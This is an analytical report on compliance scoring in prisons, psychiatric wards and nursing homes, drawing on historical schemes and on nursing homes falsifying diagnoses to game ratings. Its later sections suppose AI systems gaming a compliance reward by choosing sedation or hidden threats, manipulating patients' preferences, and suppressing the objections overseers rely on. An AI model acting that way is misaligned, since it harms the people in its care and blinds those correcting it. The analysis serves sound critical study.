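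Several prisoners told Statewatch that their assessments contained false information, such as the wrong offence or a co-defendant's details. Some Black and minority ethnic prisoners said assessors had labelled them gang members without evidence. One prisoner objected when staff raised his risk score partway through his sentence. He said they then accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", a term for conduct in prison that resembles the pattern of a person's crime.

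If his account is accurate, this is looping in Goffman's sense, in which the man reacted to the score. A psychologist might answer that some people's crimes do involve furious arguments with anyone who crosses them, and that a quarrel over a score could be a real example of this. It is impossible to tell without the file. The accusation would be easier to defend if staff had first checked whether his complaint about the score was correct.

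Statewatch campaigns against this kind of profiling, and people with grievances are the most likely to contact it, so the interviews don't show how common errors are. But the Prison Reform Trust reports the same problem from its advice service. Prison staff copy inaccurate information from one OASys report into the next, which makes it hard to find and correct the original mistake. The charity also found errors in a large government dataset, in facts as basic as the type of sentence someone was serving. Prison records of someone's attitude deserve at least as much suspicion.

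Candour can also work against a prisoner. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now helps run a social enterprise, told Statewatch that fellow prisoners had warned him about speaking openly to assessors, because anything he admitted could count as a risk factor. A prisoner who follows that advice gives the assessor less information and may look evasive.

### Prisoners who maintain their innocence

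The difficulty is worse for a prisoner who says he did not commit the crime. To show that his risk has fallen, he may have to explain why he offended and complete a course on changing that behaviour. If he is innocent and tells the truth, he can do neither. A guilty prisoner who admits everything and says the right things on the course can be released earlier than him.

Andrew Malkinson's is the best-known recent case in England. A jury convicted him of rape in 2004, and the judge gave him a life sentence with a minimum term of about seven years. He maintained his innocence and served 17 years. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2023, after DNA evidence pointed to another man.

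The official reply is that parole boards cannot retry cases. If a panel released people because it privately doubted the verdict, it would be doing the appeal court's job with less evidence. The English courts settled on a compromise in 2000, in the case of Owen Oyston, a businessman serving a sentence for a rape he denied. The Parole Board must assume that the conviction is correct. It may consider denial as one factor, but must not treat it as an automatic bar to release. There is also a practical reason to consider denial, since a panel that knows nothing about what led to a violent crime will find it harder to judge whether the same circumstances could arise again.

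That last reason supports treating denial as missing information but not as a danger in itself, and the research gives little reason to see it as one. In 2005 the Canadian psychologists Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon combined the results of dozens of studies of people convicted of sexual offences, and found that denying the offence had almost no relationship with committing another. In 2015 a British team led by Leigh Harkins studied OASys records of several thousand men and found that those who denied responsibility were somewhat less likely to commit another sexual offence.

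Wrongful convictions probably explain little of this. If guilty deniers reoffended at a rate of 10 per cent, and one denier in 20 was innocent and never offended, the rate for the whole group would still be 9.5 per cent. Many guilty men may deny a crime because they are ashamed of it, which is compatible with not wanting to repeat it. Some smaller studies have found that denial does predict reoffending in particular groups, such as men who offended within their own families. Most of the research concerns sexual offences, so it is much weaker evidence about men who deny a murder.

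Refusing a course is not reliable evidence of danger. For years the main programme for sexual offenders in English and Welsh prisons expected participants to discuss their offences. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice published a comparison of 2,562 men who had taken it with a much larger group of similar men who had not. About 10 per cent of those who took the course committed another sexual offence, compared with 8 per cent of the others. The study was not randomised, so unmeasured differences between the groups might explain the gap, but it gave no support to the idea that attending made men safer. The prison service dropped the programme that year, and its main replacement for medium-risk men accepts those who deny their offences.

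A model could repeat the old mistake of treating denial as a sign of risk even without an item called "denial". Where parole panels usually keep deniers in prison, those prisoners will have fewer completed courses, longer stays and more entries about poor motivation. A model trained on those records to predict parole decisions would predict further refusals, often correctly. If it were trained to predict reoffending instead, it might learn that denial hardly affects the prediction, and so treat these prisoners more fairly than some panels have.

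The Prison Reform Trust describes a related problem for people with very long sentences, including those who admit their crimes. Prisons mostly expect them to follow the rules, but probation staff and the Parole Board look for evidence of personal change. Some prisoners told the charity's researchers that they had behaved well for years without getting any closer to release, so a better compliance score would have been of limited use to them.

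### British plans up to September 2026

The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) promised to introduce AI across prisons, probation and courts. On 24 September 2026 the ministry published a review of the plan's first year, which also sets out the next phase. Most of the digital achievements HMPPS lists for 2026 are administrative, such as calculating release dates, checking identities and getting court warrants to the right prison. The list includes no new violence score and no new evaluation of the Estimator.

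Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS) is replacing OASys. It began as a pilot in December 2024, and HMPPS launched the sentence-planning part nationally in April 2026. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues wrote in July that ARNS would take over from OASys during the year and would still use statistical predictions of reoffending. Prisoners with false entries in their OASys files will care whether staff copy those entries into ARNS.

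HMPPS also launched Justice Transcribe nationally in April. The tool records and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise, and had summarised more than 800,000 meetings by early June. A transcript could record in a person's own words why they refused something, which an OASys rating does not do, but a bad summary could add a new error to the file.

Ten days before the ministry's review, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights published a much less optimistic report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The harms the committee had heard about included the use of AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

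The proposals closest to measuring compliance concern people outside prison. In 2025, a government-commissioned sentencing review suggested that AI could use a person's compliance history to help decide whether they are suitable for a community sentence. It also suggested an AI assistant that would analyse compliance data to predict breaches of the conditions of a sentence or release. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues list these as possible future uses, and neither is in operation.

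A breach can be a missed appointment or something serious, such as a man going to the home of a former partner whom a court has told him to avoid. If a model were trained to predict any breach, it would learn to predict both kinds, and a woman who skipped a meeting because it clashed with her shift at work could get a higher score for it. Probation officers could respond to that score by moving her next appointment to the evening, or by starting the process of sending her back to prison.

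## What compliance scores did in institutions before AI

Hospitals and prisons tried to raise compliance long before they had software for it. They scored people's behaviour and rewarded or penalised them based on the score. These schemes are the closest thing to direct evidence on optimising for compliance, which most current AI systems don't try to do.

### Token economies

In the early 1960s, the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin began rewarding long-term patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois for useful behaviour, a scheme they called a token economy. *Token Reinforcement*, a post from ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, defines a token economy as a list of target behaviours, tokens that people earn for them, and a menu of things the tokens can buy.

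Patients earned tokens for looking after themselves and for jobs such as serving meals. The psychologists chose the rewards by looking at what patients did most when they were free to do it, then charged tokens for those things. Patients could buy time off the ward, more privacy or goods from the hospital shop. A few minutes with a nurse or the ward physician were free, but patients had to pay for a longer talk, or to see the psychologist or social worker in private. A patient with a complaint might therefore have had to earn tokens before discussing it at length.

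*The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics* (Ayllon and Azrin, 1965) reported six experiments. The rewarded behaviour fell considerably when the tokens stopped and rose again as soon as they resumed. This is strong evidence that the tokens worked, but also that the gains depended on them. That dependence doesn't discredit the method, since most people would stop going to work if they weren't paid. But it means that a patient's token count, like the good behaviour Goffman saw staff reward, was weak evidence of her recovery.

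A trial that Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz published in 1977, with three groups of 28 long-stay patients, provides better evidence of lasting benefit. More than nine in ten patients in a programme built around a token economy left hospital and stayed out for at least three months. The figure was about seven in ten for a therapeutic community and fewer than half for an ordinary state hospital. The token programme also taught social and practical skills, so the tokens were probably not the only reason for its better results.

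Token economies did not turn refusals into symptoms. If a woman refused to clean the dining room, the attendant withheld her token without having to decide whether she was ill, lazy or tired of working for the hospital. Ayllon and Azrin defined the behaviours precisely enough for attendants to run the scheme themselves. These definitions partly protected patients from an attendant's moods, but they also meant nobody had to ask why a patient had refused.

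### START

The US Bureau of Prisons tried similar ideas on prisoners it had failed to control. START, short for Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training, ran from September 1972 to March 1974 at the federal prison hospital in Springfield, Missouri. It was for men whose repeated violence had kept them in segregation, apart from other prisoners. The Bureau considered 99 men and took 19, without warning them or giving them a chance to object.

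*Clonce v. Richardson* (1974), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes how the programme worked, based on facts both sides in the lawsuit accepted. A new arrival started on the lowest level, with at most two showers and two hours of exercise a week, and no radio, television or prison shop. He could have a Bible and his home-town newspaper, but had to earn a promotion before he could read *Ebony*, *Muhammad Speaks*, Marxist writings or books on the rights of Chicanos. Staff monitored everything he did and said to judge his progress. Under the revised rules, he could leave the lowest level within a week and finish the programme in about nine months. Staff would then recommend restoring the time off his sentence that he had forfeited.

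The programme aimed to prepare men for ordinary prison life, not for life outside, so it optimised almost purely for compliance. But the men were in the programme because of violence, and a man who rose through its levels might have been attacking fewer people as well as arguing less. By the end, seven had completed the programme, four were resisting it and three had made little progress. With so few men and no comparison group, these numbers can't show whether it worked.

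The court appointed three experts, one of whom was Azrin. One report was generally favourable to START and another was generally unfavourable. The third expert approved of the design of such programmes but insisted that they should be voluntary. The judgment does not identify which expert wrote which report.

The Bureau closed START before the judge could rule, saying that it had too few suitable prisoners and cost too much. The judge still held that prisoners were entitled to a hearing before being transferred into a programme like START, even if the Bureau called it treatment, because the transfer was a major change in their conditions. He dismissed the remaining questions as moot, including whether a man could withdraw without penalty and whether the programme violated freedom of speech, so the court never decided whether a prison could make political reading a reward for good behaviour.

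### Injections for swearing

Staff at the Iowa Security Medical Facility, which held prisoners and other people with signs of mental illness, punished people who broke the rules by injecting them with apomorphine, a drug that made them vomit for between 15 minutes and an hour. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973), a doctor at the facility testified that staff could give it for swearing, lying, talking, giving away cigarettes against orders or not getting up. A nurse would give the injection on another inmate's report, even if no nurse or doctor had seen the offence. People who had consented to the treatment could not withdraw their consent.

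The facility's doctor said the drug had changed behaviour in 50 to 60 per cent of cases. An outside expert said that even supporters of such methods claimed only 20 to 50 per cent, and he considered the injections worse than a controlled beating. Without settling this disagreement, the court ruled that making someone vomit for a minor breach of the rules was cruel and unusual punishment unless he had knowingly consented and could withdraw his consent at any time. The court also required a doctor to authorise each injection, based on something that a member of the professional staff had personally seen.

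That last condition is relevant to automated systems because a single unverified report can also raise a person's risk score. A higher score is much less cruel than an injection, but the person may have just as little chance to say the report is wrong.

### Points and levels on children's wards

Many psychiatric units for children and teenagers adopted a milder scheme, the point-and-level system. Staff add or deduct points for a child's behaviour during the day, and the total determines the child's level and privileges, such as a later bedtime or a trip out.

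*Methods and Strategies for Reducing Seclusion and Restraint*, a review of research on these units, notes criticisms that such systems are counterproductive and sometimes punitive. Critics also say the systems don't account for whether a child is capable of the behaviour staff want. A boy who can't sit still for an hour loses the same points as one who refuses to. Some units in the review had replaced their behavioural programmes and reported that the old approach had often increased conflict with staff or made outbursts worse. At one unit, people saw the staff as "point-tallyers", and the staff felt undervalued.

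In 2009 the nursing researcher Wanda Mohr and her colleagues argued that point-and-level systems could set off the crises that end in seclusion or restraint. A girl might lose points, protest, lose more points for protesting and end up on the floor with three adults holding her. Goffman called this kind of cycle looping. The evidence that it happens often is weak, because much of it comes from units that had already decided to change. Where restraint fell in those units, the new methods may have helped more than dropping the points.

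### Privilege levels in English prisons

The prison service in England and Wales introduced Incentives and Earned Privileges (IEP) in 1995. Officers placed each prisoner on a basic, standard or enhanced level based on how they judged his behaviour, and the level affected privileges such as visits and spending money. *Typology of prisoner compliance* quotes the official aims, which included responsible behaviour, hard work and a safer, better controlled prison.

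About 30 prisons started the scheme in mid-1995, without training their staff, and the rest followed by early 1996. Alison Liebling and other Cambridge criminologists studied five prisons over two years and found no significant overall improvement in prisoners' behaviour. Lord Avebury raised this result with the government (Hansard, 1999), and the minister replied that the researchers had studied the scheme at an early stage.

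*Incentives and Earned Privileges Revisited* (Liebling, 2008) described the scheme's effects on prisoners' behaviour, their sense of fairness and their relationships with staff as mainly negative. Most prisoners accepted the principle of earning privileges but thought officers applied it unfairly, and many were unsure of the rules or how to appeal. Staff, however, felt more confident and less intimidated by prisoners, so a prison that judged the scheme by asking its officers might have thought it a success.

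Liebling also found that officers normally exercised authority through their relationships with prisoners and turned to the rules when those relationships failed. A man's privilege level could therefore partly reflect how well he got on with the officers on his wing. Liebling attributed some of the harm to the punitive climate in which the scheme began, so the same three levels might have worked better in a calmer period. But ministers made the scheme stricter in 2013. To earn privileges, prisoners then had to show that they were working towards their rehabilitation as well as stay out of trouble.

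A new incentives policy replaced IEP in 2020 but kept the three levels. In Prison Reform Trust's *Restoring responsibility should be at the heart of government's new prison behaviour scheme*, prisoners described the old scheme as mainly a means of punishment. They complained that officers' entries on their records were biased towards the negative, that few people checked individual decisions, and that they had no right of appeal. These prisoners chose to contribute, so their views may not represent those of all prisoners. If they are right about the entries, a man's record might show that he swore at breakfast but omit the three quiet weeks that followed, and a model trained on such records would have no data on his good behaviour to offset the swearing.

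### False diagnoses in American nursing homes

The best-documented case of staff changing diagnoses to improve a score involves a quality measure, not a compliance measure. CMS, the federal regulator, publishes the percentage of long-stay residents in each nursing home who receive antipsychotic drugs, and since 2015 this has counted towards the home's star rating. The aim was to protect residents, because homes sometimes use these drugs to sedate people with dementia, and the drugs increase their risk of death. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, who may have a good medical reason to take the drugs.

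A home can therefore improve its score by giving fewer residents antipsychotics, or by recording that more of them have schizophrenia. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antipsychotic to a woman with dementia who pushes her carer away at bath time. She counts against the home until someone adds schizophrenia to her assessment. Schizophrenia rarely begins in old age, so a new diagnosis at 80 should be surprising.

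*CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs*, a report by the inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG), compared these assessments with Medicare insurance claims. Nearly a third of the residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia in 2018 had no claim for treatment of it that year or the year before. The Center for Medicare Advocacy puts the number at more than 29,000 out of 98,227. About 71 per cent of those without a supporting claim had at least one claim for an antipsychotic. A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, since a resident with long-settled schizophrenia might go two years without a doctor billing for it.

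The trend is harder to explain innocently. HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* found that the number of residents with an unsupported report of schizophrenia rose by 194 per cent between 2015 and 2019. By 2019 these reports were concentrated in 99 homes, where at least a fifth of residents had one. Homes also gave more residents anticonvulsants, which the measure does not count. The share of long-stay residents prescribed a psychotropic drug stayed at about 80 per cent from 2011 to 2019.

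HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), a review of reports of 40 inspections from 2018 to 2021, shows how staff used schizophrenia diagnoses to lower their homes' official rates of antipsychotic use. At one home, the rate fell from more than 80 per cent to 5 per cent within a few years, while staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records. A director of nursing told inspectors that everyone knew "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". Some homes sent the regulator "corrections" that replaced accurate assessments with false ones. At two homes, company officials told staff to use the diagnosis for anyone on an antipsychotic who had one of more than 200 other conditions, including epilepsy and alcoholism.

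Some staff objected and were overruled. One director of nursing reportedly refused to sign assessments until staff had added a schizophrenia diagnosis. A physician assistant at one home complained that once residents have such a diagnosis, it "follows them around forever". Families often did not know about the diagnosis. In some cases, clinicians attributed the symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before anyone had properly examined the resident.

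The inspectors' interviews establish that some staff falsified diagnoses to improve the score. But HHS OIG chose the 40 inspections partly because they had found problems, so they can't be used to estimate how common the practice was. Other evidence suggests it was not widespread. In a study summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, Theresa Shireman and colleagues looked at residents with dementia before and after the government's campaign against antipsychotics began in 2012, and again around the change to the star ratings in 2015. Neither policy was associated with a rise in new diagnoses that would exempt a resident from the measure. Both sets of findings could be right if a small number of homes did most of the relabelling, since a national average could hide them. The inspections and the study also used different data and covered different residents.

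The regulator has since made this harder. It began routine audits of schizophrenia coding in early 2023 and lowers the ratings of homes that fail. Fortune (2023) reported that officials had no plans at the time to notify the relatives of residents with a wrong diagnosis. Since January 2026, a diagnosis exempts a resident only if insurance records support it, and the measure also counts prescriptions filled at any point in the quarter. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) estimated that these changes would raise the national rate from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent. Not all of the rise comes from false diagnoses, because the old measure covered only seven days of drug use.

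The new measure has had errors of its own. At first it wrongly counted some residents with a genuine history of schizophrenia. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide* (2026) says the regulator corrected this in April. The measure also counted some hospice patients who should have been exempt, about 2 per cent of the residents in the measure for the first quarter. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* (2026) gives 28 October as the correction date. Homes can also lose points for drugs that residents never took. Provider's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* gives the example of a hospital sending a resident back with a new prescription, which the pharmacy fills before the home can cancel it.

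HHS OIG recommended that CMS publish its audit findings, monitor chains of homes for suspicious patterns and do more to keep families informed. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, and pointed out that its own inspections had caught the cases in question. HHS OIG still lists all three as unimplemented, with an update due in May 2027.

Staff in these homes added schizophrenia diagnoses because doing so improved a score, an example of what economists call Goodhart's law. They did not need to believe that a resident's behaviour was a symptom of the illness, but the process often started with that behaviour. An earlier HHS OIG review of the same inspections found that homes gave antipsychotics to people with dementia to manage their behaviour for the benefit of staff. The woman at bath time could push a carer because her shoulder hurt, be given a sedating drug for it, and then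 have a psychotic illness added to her records to justify the drug.

### What carries over to AI

At some of the nursing homes, the electronic record system alerted staff to any resident who was on an antipsychotic but had no schizophrenia diagnosis, prompting nurses to add one. The alert followed a fixed rule. A learning system rewarded for improving a company's star ratings could find the same solution without anyone proposing it, because adding a diagnosis is much cheaper than hiring enough staff to calm people without drugs. It would have to be able to suggest or enter diagnoses, which the ward and prison models in use today can't do.

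The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nurses knew that the diagnoses were false, and some told inspectors so. If an AI system had suggested each diagnosis with a plausible reason, staff might have had fewer doubts to report. Some of IEP's failures came from officers applying the rules differently, and software could apply them more consistently. It could also log every change to a record. Investigators caught the nursing homes partly by comparing two databases, and they could check a well-kept log in the same way.

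People in the older schemes also usually knew how the schemes worked. A patient at Anna State Hospital could see what earned a token, and a START prisoner knew which level he was on. A prisoner with a high risk score may not know he has one. If he doesn't, he can't adjust his behaviour to lower the score, as people did to earn tokens, but he can't easily dispute it either.

None of these schemes counted how many refusals were justified, so they cannot be used to estimate how often optimising for compliance would penalise dissent. The closest example is START, whose records listed four men as resisting the programme. The court later held that the Bureau had violated prisoners' rights by transferring them to START without a hearing, so the four had at least one good reason to resist.

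## What changes when an AI system optimises a compliance measure

A hospital can use software to predict noncompliance without using it to raise compliance. For example, the software might estimate how likely each patient is to refuse the evening medication. A nurse who sees a high estimate for a woman on a locked ward could ring the doctor in the afternoon, and the woman might get an answer about her drowsy mornings before she is offered the tablet.

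If a manager tells the ward to cut its predicted refusals by a fifth, the staff will look for ways to meet that target. Some of those ways may be bad, but each depends on a person who might object, as some staff did over the false schizophrenia diagnoses in American nursing homes.

The software could also choose how to respond when a patient refuses. It could do this through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions raise a numerical reward. It would try different responses and repeat those that reduced refusals. If the reward is compliance, the system could end up sedating people who complain without anyone having proposed it. It can be hard to tell whether staff or the software is choosing, because a nurse who approves every recommendation without reading it has left the choice to the software.

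### The nearest real systems

No published account seems to describe a ward, prison or care home where software chooses interventions to raise compliance. Such a system could exist, since institutions don't always publish what they install, but the systems they do describe are more modest.

Ardic's *Clinical AI agents* (2026) reviewed medical systems that plan and act towards a goal, and found mostly technical tests and proofs of concept, with little evaluation in routine care. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London is still investigating how to use such agents safely (ICT&health, *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI*, 2026). PhippsBot, a psychiatric tool in development, helps doctors gather information and makes no decisions (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards*, 2026). Finland's prison service designed RISE AI to recommend services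 for prisoners. The system is meant to reduce reoffending, and staff make the decisions (Puolakka, *Smart Prisons and Artificial Intelligence Systems Expand in Finland*).

The closest match is software for people who take their medication at home. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) tested a system that learns which messages get people with type 2 diabetes to take their drugs. A review of similar work in heart disease, *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for monitoring medication adherence among cardiovascular disease patients*, cites a study of 186 people in which nudges chosen by reinforcement learning raised adherence by 10.3 per cent. However, studies report their baselines and comparison groups inconsistently, according to the review.

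These systems optimise a compliance measure, but they look fairly harmless because they can only send messages, which a patient at home can ignore. An earlier simulation, *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support*, shows how such software might handle a patient's reasons. It modelled a system that learns each person's "adherence barriers", such as forgetfulness or concern about side effects, and sends messages to match. If the concern is unfounded, a well-chosen message could help. But the woman on the ward may need a smaller dose, and software that can only send messages would keep adjusting the messages instead.

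### Goodhart's law

A ward's compliance measure, M, might be the share of offered doses that patients take. In ordinary months, M is a reasonable guide to the patients' welfare, W, because patients are better off and refuse less when doctors listen and the doses suit them. Goodhart's law applies when people start choosing actions in order to raise M. The economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

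El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put this into mathematics. In the notation used here, their model is

M = W + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy, meaning everything that moves the measure without moving welfare. On a ward, ξ would include fear of staff, heavy sedation and refusals that nobody writes down. If ξ varies much less than W, the two measures correlate strongly. But anyone who picks the options with the highest M will also tend to pick options with an unusually high ξ.

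How much harm this does depends on how common extreme values of the discrepancy ξ are. If W and ξ are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and W among the top-scoring options weakens very slowly, and optimising M stays useful for a long time. If extreme values of ξ are common enough compared with extreme values of W, the correlation turns negative and raising M further lowers W. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of the law. In the weak form, raising M further is merely useless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a more reassuring case, in which extreme values of W are more common than extreme values of ξ and optimising M keeps helping.

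El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be in the bad case. If M and W have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than about the top half of options can backfire. Choosing safely from the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. A count of refused tablets is unlikely to track welfare anywhere near that closely.

Their basic model treats optimising as picking from a fixed set of options. A system on a ward would intervene, so the measure can fail more directly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, one of which is causal. Good care improves welfare and also reduces refusals, so the two go together. But an action that reduces refusals by another route may do nothing for welfare, or damage it.

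### A worked example

Suppose patients on a ward refuse 100 doses a month. In 60 cases the patient has a good reason, such as a side effect that nobody has looked into. The other 40 refusals come from symptoms, such as a belief that the pharmacist has put a transmitter in the tablet. The software can choose one of three policies:

- It can have a doctor review doses and complaints, which fixes the cause of 18 refusals.
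- It can threaten to withdraw privileges, which silences 40.
- It can have staff sedate people who refuse, which removes 50.

Suppose also that threats work mainly on people who can weigh them, so 32 of the 40 refusals that threats stop had a good reason. Sedation works equally well on everyone, so it stops half of the refusals that had a good reason and half of those that didn't.

| Policy | Refusals removed | Refusals left | Good reasons dealt with | Good reasons silenced |
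|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix causes | 18 | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Threaten privileges | 40 | 60 | 0 | 32 |
| Sedate | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

If the reward is the number of refusals removed, the software selects sedation, because it removes 50, more than any other option. It would make the same choice whether all 100 refusals had a good reason or none did, as long as each option still removed the same number. Thirty justified refusals would disappear from the drug charts without anyone investigating them.

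Suppose the hospital notices this and deducts 15 points for sedation. Sedation now scores 35, so the software switches to threats, which still score 40. Threats are less dangerous than injections, but they silence a slightly larger number of justified refusals. For fixing causes to score highest, the hospital would have to deduct more than 32 points for sedation and more than 22 for threats. It would also have to anticipate every other policy the software could choose. For example, transferring the patients who refuse most often to another ward would score highest if it removed 19 refusals and carried no penalty.

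These figures are invented, and others would give a better result. If the hospital could deal with 51 of the 60 good reasons, fixing causes would beat sedation even without a penalty. A compliance target is therefore most dangerous where staff have little time or power to fix problems.

Few hospitals would let software order an injection, but a threat can be mild and hard to recognise. For example, software that schedules garden visits could learn that refusals fall when people who refused the day before go last. This would put pressure on people to comply without staff having to threaten anyone aloud.

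### How the system changes its own evidence

The example assumes that staff record refusals in the same way whatever the software does. On a real ward, staff would act on its output, and their actions would change the records it learns from.

Two patients might each raise their voice ten times a month. If the software has flagged one of them, staff might check on him every hour and record six of the ten incidents, but check on the other man less often and record three. A model retrained on these records would treat the flagged man as twice as disruptive, and the original flag would look justified. This example is hypothetical, and the size of the effect on real wards is unknown.

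Sedation creates a different problem, because it hides whether the prediction was right. If staff sedate a flagged patient and he attacks nobody, they can't tell from the record whether the injection prevented an attack or he was never going to attack anyone.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, show that this can mislead doctors about who needs treatment. A model that ignores past treatment predicts risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors carry on as before. One such model gave people with asthma a low risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. A doctor who sent them home because of the low score would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. A ward model could similarly give a low score to a dangerous man whom staff had always sedated in time.

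Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't solve this. van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model that estimates the risk of heart disease, using blood-pressure medication as one input. For one 75-year-old smoker, the estimate is 15 per cent if she takes the medication and 11 per cent if she doesn't. The higher estimate doesn't mean that the drug is harming her, because doctors tend to prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk. A ward model that included sedation might associate it with violence for the same reason.

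Doctors need an estimate of the risk under each treatment they are considering. That requires suitable data and assumptions about cause and effect. If a ward sedated everyone above a certain score, its own records could not be used to estimate the risk for those patients without sedation, because there would be no similar unsedated patients to compare them with.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

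Acting on a prediction can also help cause the event it predicts. Staff might isolate a flagged man, who becomes frightened and angry at being locked in and hits the next nurse to open the door. His file would then show a high score followed by an assault.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients and still look accurate. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, and keeps it for those whom a model expects to live longest. People with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these patients lose a treatment that would have helped them. They die sooner, and the model's predictions look better than before.

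Wards usually intervene with the people at highest risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this can create a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, but only if the intervention makes the outcome worse for at least some patients. That is less likely for treatments that have passed a trial. Whether isolation meets the condition would depend on how often it provokes violence compared with how often it prevents it.

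Accuracy can mislead a hospital, as this invented example shows. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If staff do nothing, 10 of the flagged patients and 18 of the unflagged patients attack someone. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.63.

| What staff do with flagged patients | Flagged patients who attack | Others who attack | AUC |
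|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 18 | 0.63 |
| Isolate them, which provokes some | 15 | 18 | 0.68 |
| Talk to them, which calms some | 4 | 18 | 0.54 |

A hospital that judged the software by its AUC would be pleased with isolation but might scrap the software after the conversations, even though they prevented six attacks. Most of the ward models are open to a related criticism from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, that tests on fixed sets of old data cannot show how an algorithm changes its surroundings.

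Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, one in ten of the patients it scores at 10 per cent risk become violent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has made no difference to the outcome. Either staff carried on as before, like the nurses who ignored the scores in the Dutch pilot, or the changes they made had no effect.

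The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. Only the predicted outcome counts as a benefit or harm, so a policy of sedating all 100 flagged patients would count as beneficial if none of them attacked anyone, even though 90 would have been peaceful anyway.

### Whether a better objective would solve the problem

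A defender of such systems could fairly object that no competent designer would score a system on a raw count of refusals, as the worked example does. A good objective would reward dealing with complaints and heavily penalise sedation, threats and injuries.

This would help, but it is hard to list everything that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Resources are limited, so the system gains by taking them from whatever its objective leaves out. If it settles into a final state, everything left out has fallen to its minimum. Overall welfare must eventually fall too if, roughly, a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or bad, and at least one of the omitted things can get bad enough. An objective for a ward might cover refusals, assaults and sedation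 but omit privacy, friendships or time to argue with a doctor.

In their main illustration, a system that recommends online content, welfare rises at first and only later falls. A ward system with modest powers might never get past the early gains. But *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that carefully designed rewards have already led to bad results for users of recommendation systems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also finds conditions under which an objective can lead to catastrophe even though it covers every attribute that people value.

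Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two remedies. In their model, the system does good if it leaves everything outside its objective unchanged. People can also keep it useful by regularly updating the objective, provided that the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't waste resources. Combining the two remedies eventually produces the best possible outcome. The defender is therefore partly right, though the improvement comes more from continual correction than from a better initial formula.

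People can keep correcting an AI system only if they find out what has gone wrong. On a locked ward, they would learn much of this from patients' objections. A system that rewards fewer objections would therefore remove some of the information staff need to correct it.

### Changing what patients want

A designer might reward patients' satisfaction instead of counting refusals, but a system can also raise satisfaction by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary man called Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so the first step scores −100. Once he has changed, he enjoys the conspiracy material, and each later step scores 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so a system that adds up his scores as they come in will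 convert him.

A patient might similarly learn that complaints go nowhere, stop expecting anything and start rating her care as fine, which would raise her score without improving her care. But psychiatric treatment should sometimes change what a person wants. The man who believed there was a transmitter in his tablet may recover and be glad that staff persisted. Carroll and colleagues found that a different story about the same numbers could make the system's influence seem desirable. The numbers alone therefore don't show whether a patient has recovered or given up.

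They compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. If the system serves only the patient's original wishes, it may hold the man to a refusal he would later regret. If it serves only his final wishes, it is free to change him, because his earlier objections no longer count. A stricter rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as doing nothing, but in some of their examples only doing nothing meets that rule.

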